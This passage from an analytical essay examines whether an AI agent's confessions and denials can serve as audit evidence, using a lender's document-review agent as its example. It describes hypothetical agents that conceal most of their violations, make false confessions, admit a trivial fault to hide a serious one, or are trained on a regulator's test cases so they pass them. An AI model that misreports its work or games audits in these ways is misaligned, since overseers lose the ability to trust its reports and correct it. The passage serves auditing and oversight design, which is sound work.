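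A developer can reward honest confessions, as OpenAI does, and still satisfy this item as long as a clean report doesn't earn more than an accurate admission. Training the model on the regulator's test cases violates it, because the model could then perform well on those cases and badly on others. Without access to training records, the regulator has only the developer's statement that neither problem occurred, so the reliability of the model's report depends on a company self-report.

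### Renewing the results

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid. For the lender's agent, these would include the model version, the system prompt, the document software and the wording of the confession request. Brundage and colleagues would also combine periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as management, reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of settings that change often.

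A full test after every small change could be too expensive, because a provider that updates its agent monthly would need about 3,600 known violations a year. One alternative is a quick test with 29 violations. If an update had raised the miss rate to 10%, this test would produce at least one miss about 95% of the time. But even if the rate had stayed at 1%, the test would produce at least one miss about a quarter of the time, so a miss should lead to a full test rather than an immediate penalty. If the regulator reuses the same 29 cases, it also has to keep them out of the developer's training data.

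### Why an admission is easier to check than a denial

A specific report is easier to check than a general one, both for an inspector and for the judge in OpenAI's confession training. If the agent reports that it left documents 4 to 14 unopened, an inspector can look up eleven entries in the log, whereas checking a report that it broke no rules means considering everything that could have gone wrong, including misread figures, invented figures and data sent to outsiders.

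In the example, a confession multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − *m*)/*f*, which is 45 for the better agent and 10 for the worse one. Silence multiplies them by *m*/(1 − *f*), which is 0.10 for the better agent and 0.82 for the worse one. An agent that conceals 80% of its violations can therefore still make useful confessions, but its silence is almost worthless as evidence.

Some denials are easy to check. For example, "I opened all fourteen documents" denies skipping any document on a short list, so a regulator can check it against the log in seconds. Open-ended denials are harder to check. A regulator can make reports more useful by requiring a specific claim about each document instead of a general assurance.

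False confessions weaken the argument because each one takes time to check. If the agent falsely confessed in half of the compliant files, an inspector would have to check 4,950 false confessions and 90 true ones, so fewer than 2% would be true. A company with something to hide might even benefit from having so many false confessions.

Admissions about goals or tendencies are also much harder to check than admissions about recorded actions. The control model in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, for example, falsely confessed to goals that would not appear in a log of actions. To check such a confession, an inspector might need to run many tests of the model's behaviour or examine its training.

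A true admission can distract an inspector from something worse. The agent might admit that it misspelled the applicant's name but not mention the eleven documents it didn't read. Once the inspector confirms the spelling mistake, the report may look more trustworthy than it is, even though its denial of any other mistakes is still unverified. A regulator can test for this by planting a trivial fault and a serious one in the same file, and counting a miss whenever the agent reports only the trivial one.

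In certain circumstances, American hearsay law also lets a court accept a statement that damages the speaker's own interests, partly because people rarely make such statements unless they believe them. That reason doesn't apply to a model, which isn't fined for confessing. A model's admissions are valuable because someone can check them. An unchecked admission deserves no special trust, and in the example 69% of the better agent's confessions are false.

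### Three uses of the same report

How much a regulator has to verify depends on how it uses the model's report. It can treat the report as a reason to inspect, as support for other evidence, or as the only proof that a company complied.

Even a poor report can help a regulator decide which files to inspect. An inspector who checks the 288 files in which the better agent confessed will find 90 violations, compared with about three in a random sample of the same size. Checking the worse agent's 218 confessions will turn up 20 violations, compared with about two at random. The regulator must also keep checking some files without confessions to maintain an independent estimate of the miss rate. It should let the lender respond before imposing a penalty, because the log may prove that the confession was false. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar chance to respond for factual errors in audits.

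A model's report corroborates other evidence only if it adds something to it. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened three documents, but the lender argues that the logging software failed. The agent's admission that it left eleven others unopened would make that excuse less plausible, unless the agent relied on the same log. In that case the report would only repeat the log, so the regulator has to trace the source of both.

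*Did you lie?* concludes that lie detectors could plausibly contribute to an audit alongside other tools, but that current ones can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

The table applies the checklist to each use. The assignments are inferences from the example and the experiments, not published standards.

| What to verify | Trigger for inspection | Corroboration | Sole proof of compliance |
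|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the one in use | Not essential | Yes | Yes |
| Complete and unaltered report | Not essential; a missing report loses a lead | Yes | Yes, for every file |
| Questions that cover the duty | Roughly | Yes, for the disputed point | Yes, for every part of the duty |
| Error rates on known violations | A rough false confession rate | Both rates; a smaller sample may do | Both rates, with about 300 violations and no miss for a claim of under 1% |
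| Tests that resemble real use | Not essential | Yes | Yes |
| No training towards clean reports | Not essential, though such training reduces the leads | Yes, especially for a clean report | Yes |
| Results renewed after updates | Not essential | Yes | Yes |

When a model's report is the only proof of compliance, the regulator is always relying on a denial, because a confession can't prove that the company complied. The regulator would need all seven items and an independent estimate of how common violations are to calculate how many remain in the files where the model reported none. If the lender has a reliable log of opened documents, it can submit that instead. For a duty that leaves no such record, the lender will struggle to find the 300 known violations needed to show that its agent's clean reports can be trusted.
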